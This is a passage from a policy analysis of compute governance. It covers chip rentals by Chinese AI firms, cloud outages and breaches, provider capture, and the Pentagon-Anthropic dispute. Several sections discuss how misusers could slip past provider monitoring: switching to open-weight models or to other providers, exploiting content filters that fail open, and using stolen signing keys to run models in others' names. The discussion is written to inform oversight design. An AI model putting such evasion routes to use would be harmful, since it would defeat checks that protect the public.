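How useful a few chips are depends on how good open-weight models are. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. A month later it ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material has an advantage over any check by a cloud company because it affects every copy of the model, including those on private computers. But the model is still much better at hacking than the previous version, which scored 33%,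 and a user with suitable data might restore some of what Moonshot removed.

Small models also benefit from extra computing power at run time. In one experiment that Goemans and colleagues cite, a model with 4 billion parameters performed as well on selected tests as o3-mini, a much more capable OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It did so through recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes many candidate answers and repeatedly combines them into better ones. At four bits per parameter, the small model's weights take up 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The result suggests that a patient user can partly make up for weak hardware by letting the model run longer, though it doesn't mean that the small model can do everything the larger one can.

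Goemans and colleagues conclude that malicious users may turn to open-weight models instead of trying to get past a closed model's safeguards. Banning users from a hosted model therefore keeps a dangerous capability from them for about as long as open-weight models lack it. After that, their access depends on how much computing power it takes to use the capability.

A delay can still be valuable. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most computing power could use it to build defenses before weaker models catch up, for example by finding and fixing security holes. They expect this to work less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defense.

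### Where Chinese AI companies went

The best-documented case of displacement involves Chinese AI companies that lost access to American chips and rented them abroad instead. Renting was generally legal, so most of this was not misuse, but it shows that determined customers look for another source of computing power when one closes.

The voice-recognition company iFlytek, which the United States put on a sanctions list in 2019, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips, so it rented them, according to employees cited in ForkLog's *Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The employees called this expensive but workable. By 2026 such rentals had become a large business. Chinese companies dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). In October, ServerNews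 relayed an estimate that China's remote access to foreign clouds was equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Companies began looking for alternatives before the November rule closed much of this route. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot had asked about Nvidia chips at European neoclouds. The company mainly wanted to run models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A week before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that some companies had contacted data center operators abroad to reserve capacity. The Reuters report relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

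Another route was renting servers inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had signed a deal for 32 servers with chips that the United States does not allow in China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents.

After the United States announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the one for Moonshot assumes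 a complete cutoff, which the rule may not achieve.

*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that data center operators in Asia approached American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. If Chinese companies had just moved to other data centers, total demand would hardly have changed, so the lower price might mean that some of them had stopped renting. However, the 7% fall could have other causes, such as new supply.

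Chinese companies can also turn to domestic hardware. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese-made chips now account for over half of the country's AI chip market, but Nvidia's are still the first choice for training frontier models. Domestic chips don't seem to have filled the gap yet. Lim (2026) writes in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November DeepSeek reportedly introduced daily limits for non-paying users and cut off long conversations to save computing power.

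The restrictions may indirectly affect misuse of open-weight models. Chinese companies release many of the best ones, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that these companies could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. If so, people who misuse open-weight models would also have to wait longer for better ones.

### What moving costs

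These companies found other ways to get chips, but they lost time and money. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists disadvantages of renting remotely, including limited allocations, delays in sending data across borders, little freedom to customize the system and sometimes a queue. A criminal planning a large training run would face most of these problems and also have to explain the project to a salesperson. Moonshot's inquiries in Europe reached the press, which suggests that asking several companies for a large cluster is hard to keep secret.

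A small customer might not pay more after switching providers. On Saturn Cloud's price list, moving from CoreWeave to a marketplace would cut the bill by about 70%. Even restricted chips can be cheap. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. Someone who needs eight chips for a week would perhaps spend an afternoon finding another provider.

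*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* explains that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones, so it also matters whether customers move toward renting or away from it. When export controls led Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, they moved to chips whose use others could in principle monitor. A rule that drove them from foreign clouds to smuggled chips might reduce their total computing power, which is the purpose of export controls, but it would make the remainder harder to observe.

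If a neocloud demands a passport from everyone who rents a single GPU, some criminals will give up. Others will run a smaller model at home, and the provider won't have the billing records that could have helped the police after an attack.

### Telling deterrence from displacement

A large provider that tightens its checks will probably see less misuse on its own servers, whether people stop or move to another provider. To tell which happened, researchers also need data from other providers. Suppose confirmed cases at the providers with new checks fall from 1,000 to 400 a year, while cases elsewhere rise from 200 to 650. If the whole rise elsewhere is due to people moving, then 450 of the 600 missing cases, or 75%, have moved. If cases elsewhere would have risen by 100 anyway, only 350 have moved, or 58%. Researchers could estimate the rise that would have happened anyway from a country or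 type of service that the new checks did not affect.

Every available measure has a weakness, so it would help to combine several:

| Measure | If people stop | If people move | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who soon appear at another provider | Few | Many | Misses false names |
| Confirmed abuse per million chip-hours at other providers | Steady | Rises | Also rises if those providers search harder |
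| Harm that victims report | Falls | Steady | Has many other causes |
| Price of small rentals with few checks | Steady or lower | May rise | Misuse is probably too small a part of demand |

Providers could produce the first measure without publishing customer lists, by using private set intersection to count the names they have in common. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer, using records of bills, usage and allocated machines. They add that providers would probably need to share the results. An audit of only one company would make a customer that had moved half its work elsewhere look as if it had halved its use.

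Governments have only begun to collect such data for Chinese rentals. In August 2026, a US agency was mapping where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). If the agency repeated this after the November rule's grace period ends on February 17, 2027, it could see which countries had gained or lost customers.

However, estimates of how much computing power China has to begin with are poor. Two analyses in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one by counting chips and the other by estimating the work they do. The second analyst says that estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of total data center capacity in China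 differ by a factor of 15. Errors that large could easily hide a shift of a few hundred thousand chips. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses rented computing power without customer checks or something similar, so the checks may be needed to measure their own effect.

Even good cloud data would not fully show where small-scale misuse goes. A person who stops renting eight GPUs may have given up or bought a computer, and the provider's records would look the same in both cases. Researchers would have to look at the harm itself, for example by examining malicious software for signs of which model helped write it. That could work for attacks that leave code behind, but it would not detect attacks still being planned.

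## What happens when a dominant provider fails or is breached?

The more computing power comes under effective checks at a few large companies, the more depends on those companies working properly. A provider's service can go down, an intruder can steal its monitoring records or get around the monitoring, or the monitoring can have a gap that applies to every customer. An outage mainly interrupts honest work, though it often interrupts misuse too. The other two failures are worse for catching misuse, because the service keeps running and nobody knows anything is wrong.

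### When the service stops

Late on October 19, 2025, a fault disrupted Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that an automated system wrongly emptied the address record of a widely used database service, so other systems couldn't find it. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. People lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and many other services, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

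AWS's account suggests that misuse could have been harder to stop that night, though it doesn't mention abuse monitoring. Machines that customers had already started kept running, but the software that manages the physical servers lost contact with many of those servers and couldn't process changes such as a shutdown until contact resumed. For several hours, AWS might have been unable to switch off an abusive customer's machine in the usual way, though it may have had other ways. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours, which could have delayed a report of a hijacked account.

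Cloud outages have disrupted some security monitoring. SentinelOne, a security company that relies on AWS, told customers on its status page during an AWS outage that their devices were still protected but that threat reports were late and its response staff could see less than usual (SentinelOne's *[NA1] Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025)). Microsoft (2026) lists its security product Defender among the services affected by its own outage on November 12, 2026.

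If a hosted model's content filter fails while the model keeps running, the risk of misuse depends on how the operator's software responds. It can block all requests until the filter is back, which delays honest users, or let them through unchecked, including attempts at misuse.

### One key for every mailbox

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and 503 individuals. They read the mail of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a US panel of government and private-sector experts.

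When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a digital pass called a token and signs it with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and admit whoever holds the token. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could make their own tokens without knowing anyone's password.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software meant to tell them apart, so the key opened essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world.

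Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage. That decision made another outage less likely but made the service easier to break into. Microsoft also had no automatic system to alert staff to the age of the remaining keys.

The hackers used only a small part of the access they had. Microsoft thinks they chose their targets carefully to avoid detection.

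The attackers targeted email, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications. An intruder with such a key might be able to use a hosted model or rent chips in another customer's name. The provider's records would then point to the innocent customer, as they did when the Storm-2139 group used stolen API keys. A signing key could open many customers' accounts at once, without the intruder having to steal keys from each customer as Storm-2139 did.

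### Who noticed, and why the logs mattered

The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. They noticed something odd on June 15, and the next day they received several alerts from their own rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual patterns in the applications that opened each mailbox. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

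The rule relied on a log that recorded access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive license, which few, if any, of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23, although the hackers had been reading its email since at least June 6. It asked for the earlier logs, but Microsoft had never collected them for customers without the license. British investigators had the same trouble checking what Microsoft told them.

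Microsoft's system did not check whether Microsoft had really issued a pass, so every customer was exposed to the same flaw, and most lacked the records that could have revealed it. But having a single provider helped once the State Department had reported the breach, because Microsoft could search for the same hackers across all its customers, find the other 21 organizations and cancel the key for everyone. If thirty companies had hosted the victims' email, the key would have opened far fewer accounts, but one victim's discovery would not have protected the customers of the other 29 companies.

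Microsoft's own records had gaps too. It investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realized it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but took six months to publish a correction.

Investigators of the Microsoft break-in got some of their best evidence from another company. The hackers had rented a server from an American compute provider, and the government used a legal order to obtain a copy of the server's disk. Analysis of the server later revealed another compromised State Department account. The provider could supply this evidence because the break-in at Microsoft had not affected its records.

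### Wiretap systems as targets

Monitoring systems hold information that intruders want. Telephone companies, for example, have systems that let police and intelligence agencies track people's communications with a court order. The hacking group Salt Typhoon breached these systems at several American companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The group broke into at least nine US telecom companies and dozens in other countries.

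The official confirmation is narrower. In a joint statement with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied "certain information" subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The statement doesn't establish that they used the wiretap systems to listen to anyone's calls. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that Chinese officials deny the allegations and that the FBI declined to say whether the hackers obtained classified material.

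The Salt Typhoon hackers took surveillance records once they were inside, but the breach is weaker evidence that central surveillance tools invite attack than critics of those tools sometimes claim. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official describes the wiretap systems as just one of several targets. Officials quoted by Fortune (2024) thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information. The wiretap systems may therefore not have been what attracted the hackers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that those systems provided the way in.

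A foreign government that obtained a list of wiretap requests could learn which of its spies the police suspect. Similarly, a criminal group could use a compute provider's list of flagged accounts to learn which of its accounts to abandon and which ones nobody had noticed.

Having many telecom companies did not prevent the intrusions. Research cited by Nextgov/FCW found that the group had compromised Cisco equipment at the American affiliate of a British company and at a South African company. Companies with different owners can still buy equipment with the same weaknesses. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's, were keeping long-term access to networks across several sectors and continents.

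### Three providers or thirty

Suppose n providers have equal shares of the market, and each has a probability p of a serious compromise in any year, independently of the others. A compromise exposes all of that provider's customers. Then:

chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

average share of customers exposed = n × p × (1/n) = p

The formula for at least one compromise is the one that gave a bad applicant's chance of getting in somewhere. With p at 1%, the results are:

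| | One provider | Three providers | Thirty providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one compromise in a year | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| Share of customers each compromise exposes | 100% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Average share exposed per year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of exposing a third or more in a year | 1% | 3% | About 1 in 4 trillion |

Small breaches are fairly common in a market with thirty providers. A market with three would go most years without a breach, but any breach would be enormous, and the chance of at least one over ten years would be 26%.

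The equal averages are reassuring only if harm grows in proportion to the number of customers exposed. It may grow faster, because an intruder who can compare many customers' records learns more from each. If harm grew with the square of the share of customers exposed, the average yearly harm would be about eight times as high with three providers as with thirty.

Someone trying to avoid monitoring needs only one provider whose monitoring has failed, and a market with thirty providers is more likely to include one at any given time than a concentrated market. However, that person would have to know which provider it was, and an intruder has good reason to keep that secret. For a large training run, the provider would also need enough capacity.

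The figure of one in four trillion holds only if the providers fail independently. Suppose all thirty use the same management software, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that someone exploits a flaw in it to break into all of them. The annual chance of exposing all customers is then at least 0.5%, however many providers there are. The compromised Cisco equipment suggests this concern is realistic.

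### Whether large providers are safer

Supporters of concentration can reply that large companies can afford better security, so p should be lower for them. If each small provider had a 3% annual chance of compromise and each large one 1%, the thirty small providers would expose 3% of customers in an average year, and the three large ones only 1%. Each year, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of the thirty was compromised. Better security is a strong argument for large providers when judged by average exposure, though a breach at one of them would still expose a third of all customers.

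But the cloud is also a high-value target because so many people use it, as the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote. Attackers put more effort into breaching a provider with ten times as many customers, so that provider needs better security just to keep the same probability of a breach.

The Microsoft case shows that a rich company may not buy the security it can afford. The Board found that other large providers had controls that Microsoft lacked:

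- Google relied as much as possible on passes that it recorded in a database when it issued them, so that it could recognize a forgery.
- Amazon's system used no reusable passes, and each signed request could authorize only one specific action.
- Oracle required each customer to have its own pair of keys.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. As at TD Bank, management's priorities mattered more than the company's resources. Oracle's example also suggests that a company can have good controls without a leading share of the market, although Oracle is itself large.

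Some evidence does point to weaker security at smaller companies. Microsoft believes that the same hackers compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a networking company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its own network, which the hackers entered in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. If Microsoft is right, the weak point was at Affirmed, and the acquisition gave the hackers a route to Microsoft's customers. The Board advised large companies to check new acquisitions for existing compromises before connecting them to their networks.

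None of this shows how neoclouds compare. The Board compared the major American providers, and nobody appears to have published breach rates for large and small compute providers.

### Limiting the damage

A large provider can limit how many customers a breach exposes without splitting into smaller companies. The Board recommended tying keys to individual customers and replacing them often and automatically, for instance every month. In the example above, if each of the three large providers divided its customers into ten groups with separate keys and staff, a compromise of one group would expose a thirtieth of all customers, the same as a breach at one of thirty small providers. This protection fails if a single administrator's account, or a flaw like the one in Microsoft's email system, gives access to all ten groups.

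Independent logs would help people notice a breach sooner. The Board wanted cloud companies to record all access to customers' business data, including access by the company itself, and to give customers these records for free. Companies would keep the records for at least six months, and would keep records of access to a signing key until two years after the key expired. The longer period might have let Microsoft find out how it lost this one. CISA's tests indicated that the hackers could not have read the emails without leaving traces in the log that the State Department used. A copy outside the provider's control is safest, because someone who has broken into the provider may be able to delete the original.

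Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, and the Board heard that few organizations had examined this one in detail. Customers' logs also help only when the customer is the victim. A hospital could see that someone else was using its account to run a hosted model, but a criminal who rents chips to write malicious software won't report their own activity. To detect that misuse, an auditor or regulator would need usage records from the provider, and would then have another collection of sensitive data to protect.

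Providers could also store less identity data. If a provider signs up 100,000 customers a year and keeps copies of their passports for five years, a breach could expose 500,000 copies. If the provider deleted each copy after 90 days and kept only the customer's name and the result of the check, the number would fall to about 25,000. But police who investigate an attack a year later could no longer examine a forged passport. A specialist company could keep the documents instead, but if thirty providers used the same specialist, one breach could expose the customers of all thirty.

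Finally, one company could monitor the model while another monitors the infrastructure it runs on. Heim and colleagues intend checks by compute providers to complement rules for AI developers, whose self-reports may not always be reliable. Investigators could also compare the two companies' records. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to process a trillion tokens. On H100s working at 20% of their peak, that takes around 280,000 chip-hours. If the operator's logs contain a trillion tokens but the compute provider billed it for 600,000 chip-hours, someone may have deleted part of the logs.

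This test is crude because efficiency varies a lot and the operator may have used the chips for something else, so only a large discrepancy would mean much. It would not reveal a few thousand missing prompts. Two content filters, one at the developer and one at the cloud company that hosts the model, would be better at catching individual requests, but less so if they made the same mistakes. If each missed 10% of dangerous requests, and half of the requests missed by one were also missed by the other, 5% would get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

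Both approaches need a cooperative model operator, so they don't help when people run open-weight models themselves. The monitors must also be separate in practice. When Google runs its own models on its own chips, it supplies both monitors, so a single breach or management decision could disable both.

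## How could large providers be captured, and by whom?

Capture happens when a monitor or regulator starts serving the interests of a company, customer or government instead of doing its job. Someone who can influence the people who run a provider may be able to weaken its monitoring without breaking into its systems. A captured provider might overlook misuse by a customer it depends on, or cut off someone who has done nothing wrong.

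### Policing partners and rivals

The cloud companies that would check AI developers also have financial stakes in them. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on the results, puts the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received shares or rights to future profits, and the developers promised to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud.

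Microsoft has since also invested in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so all three of the largest cloud companies have put money into the same developer.

A stake can make enforcement much more expensive for the provider. Suppose a cloud company earns a yearly profit of R from renting chips to a developer and owns a share s of it. The developer is worth V, and losing the chips would reduce that value by a fraction d. Cutting the developer off would then cost the cloud company, in the first year:

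R + s × d × V

For example, a cloud company might earn $300 million in profit from renting computing power to an AI developer worth $200 billion, and own 10% of that developer. If refusing service cut the developer's value by 20%, the cloud company would lose $4.3 billion, over 14 times the lost rental profit alone. If the developer were a rival in which it had no stake, it would lose only the $300 million. It might even gain by refusing service if enough of the rival's customers switched to its own models. The cloud company therefore has reason to be lenient with partners and strict with rivals.

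Monitoring could also give a provider useful business information. According to FTC staff, at least one cloud company received weekly revenue figures and customer numbers from its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. If a provider asked rival developers how many chips they needed, and what for, as part of a know-your-customer check, it would collect similar information from companies that never agreed to a partnership.

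Some contracts limit how a developer releases its models. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively couldn't offer a new model on its own service before the cloud company had it too. Such a term could stop a developer from trying a model first on its own service, where it can watch for misuse itself.

The FTC report contains no case of a cloud company overlooking a partner's misuse, so it is evidence only of a motive to do so. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the information they had from the companies went only up to September 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair a few days after the report, dissented from part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the report's significance under the Trump administration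 uncertain.

A provider also has reasons to act against a partner. A scandal could damage the provider's other business, and one cloud company told the FTC that it could resell its partner's computing capacity or use it internally if the partner couldn't pay. Developers now tend to rent from several clouds, so a second provider might notice what the first ignored, though this helps less if the second provider is also an investor.

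The conflict of interest is strongest for large training runs, because the few customers who can pay for them are mostly the provider's partners or rivals. A customer who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model is neither, and the provider's main reason not to monitor that customer is the cost of checking. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a company that trains models in its own data centers, but someone outside the company would have to verify its reports.

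### Influence over the regulator

Officials who write rules for cloud companies often have to ask those companies how data centers and AI models work. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of parliament in February 2026 that the company had written a draft AI bill, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An official without comparable expertise may not notice what such a draft leaves out, although offering one is not improper and the government can reject it.

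Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that concentration among AI developers could increase regulatory capture. They argue that training a leading model is very expensive but serving another user is cheap, so the developer with the most users has the lowest average cost. This pushes the market towards a monopoly or a small group of firms, which can then lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

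Vipra and Korinek also see a safety advantage in concentration. Competition can push developers to release products quickly and spend less on safety research, so a few dominant firms might take the risk of malicious use more seriously. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating these firms somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and quality. However, a utility regulator needs to know a company's business in detail, which makes the shortage of independent experts a bigger problem.

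Companies can also fund the organizations that advise governments. The Brookings Institution, which published Vipra and Korinek's paper, discloses support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, and says that donations do not influence its findings. The paper's conclusions are unfavorable to those companies, so it is a poor example of capture, but it does show that they fund an institution that publishes research on their industry.

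Heim and colleagues expect customer checks to have only a limited effect on competition. Their scheme would cover only providers that can support large-scale AI and customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both arguments can be right, because much depends on which customers the rules cover. Suppose that running any system of customer checks costs at least $3 million a year:

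| Provider | H100-equivalents | Yearly revenue if all are rented at $2 an hour | Share spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average small operator | 1,600 | $28 million | 11% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | $15 billion | 0.02% |

Heim and colleagues' scheme would spare small providers, which have too few chips to support a frontier training run. But checking people who run open-weight models on a few chips would require a rule that covers every rental, including those from small providers. The rules that would do the most about small-scale misuse are therefore also the most likely to drive small providers out of the market. A government could reduce the cost of compliance by paying for a shared identity service.

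Very large providers can also become hard to punish. If a regulator ordered Amazon to stop renting servers, the order would disrupt services at hospitals, banks and other customers who had done nothing wrong, so Amazon would not find the threat very believable. A fine is more realistic, but it has to be large enough to matter to the company.

The FTC study suggests that regulators can rely less on what companies choose to tell them. The agency used a legal power to demand internal documents, and some were less flattering than the companies' public statements. One cloud company had publicly described its investment and its partner's promise to buy cloud services as separate deals, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. But the FTC removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so outsiders often can't tell which company did what.

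### A customer that the provider cannot suspend

A large customer can ask for exemptions from the rules before it signs a contract. The best-documented example is Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported on leaked documents about its terms. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use their cloud services, or suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service.

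Google described the arrangement differently in a statement quoted by The Intercept (2024), saying that the ministries using its commercial cloud "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Both accounts could be true, since a customer can promise to follow the rules even if the provider has agreed not to suspend it for breaking them. The provider could still complain or perhaps sue, but it couldn't do what Microsoft did when it disabled services to an Israeli military unit.

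The contract also reportedly includes a way to warn Israel about secret investigations. A court can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. According to The Wire, Google or Amazon would then have to send Israel a payment in shekels within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount would match the telephone code of the country where the order came from, with zeros added to make four digits. An order from the United States (+1) would lead to a payment of 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy (+39) to a payment of 3,900. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that the money goes to Israel's Finance Ministry. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

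If a company suspected of misusing AI had a similar term in its contract, it would learn of an investigation within a day and could delete evidence held elsewhere. Few private customers could demand such a term, though a developer that wanted 60,000 linked chips might have enough bargaining power to try.

Google and Amazon accepted such terms in the Nimbus contract even though they could have afforded to lose it. A large provider should be better able to refuse, because it depends less on any one customer. Competition may have contributed, since a company that refuses a condition risks losing the contract to one that accepts it. A law that invalidated any contract term preventing a provider from stopping serious misuse would remove this pressure, because no bidder could bind itself to such a term.

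Governments have a legitimate reason to want protection from suspension. A state that keeps its tax or health records on a foreign company's servers could be in serious trouble if that company or its home government cut off access.

### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). According to *Life under sanctions*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The US then imposed sanctions on four of the court's judges.

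Microsoft disputes that it cut off the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC". The statement does not make clear who disconnected Khan. Milward told the British committee that it was the ICC's decision. When a member said that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions, Milward agreed, but added that the ICC can switch its own users' accounts on and off.

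Whoever closed the account, the pressure came from the US government. American companies generally may not provide services to people under this kind of sanction, so a company that wanted to keep serving Khan would have had to get permission or risk a penalty. A government can use a provider's ability to cut off criminals quickly to cut off an official whose investigations it opposes.

Members of the British committee worried that the same could happen to their own government. Milward replied that Microsoft would soon have no business if it willingly cut off customers, and that it had promised to defend government customers in American courts. Microsoft's commercial interest is a good reason to expect it to resist informal pressure, but it is less reassuring when a valid sanctions order leaves the company no legal choice.

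### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use providers to pressure an AI developer. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift all its safeguards on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

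On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft both supply the military. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced Amazon to choose between its military contracts and renting chips to Anthropic, which owns very few.

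The actual restriction was narrower. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, explains that a ban on all commercial activity goes beyond the plain terms of the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the formal notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

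The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

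Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

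The Pentagon also has a serious argument, since a military that relies on a model has reason to worry if a private company can change what the model will do. But Anthropic's limits were also rules against misuse, and a government customer wanted them removed. If developers or cloud companies expect to lose business whenever they enforce such rules against the state, they may stop doing so.

Having more providers protects against some of this pressure. Suppose a government informally asks every provider to drop a lawful customer, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 12.5% with three providers and about one in a billion with thirty. The companies' decisions would not really be independent, as the payment blockade of WikiLeaks suggests, but the customer would still have more places to go. Having more American providers doesn't help against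 a law that binds all of them, which is why Khan needed a provider in another country.

### Sharing data without colluding

Providers could catch more misuse by sharing what they know, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The risk depends on what the companies share and what they agree to do with it:

| What rivals share or agree on | How it could help | Likely competition concern |
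|---|---|---|
| Technical warning signs, such as an attacker's internet addresses | Each company can recognize the same attacker | Low |
| Names of customers banned for confirmed abuse | A banned customer has more trouble starting again elsewhere | Moderate, especially if the others feel obliged to follow |
| How much computing each customer buys | Reveals customers who split their work | Higher, because it exposes sales and customers' plans |
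| A joint refusal to serve a customer | Closes the market to an abuser | High, because it may be an illegal boycott |
| A joint limit on developing or selling AI | Might give defenders more time | Highest, because it directly restricts competition |

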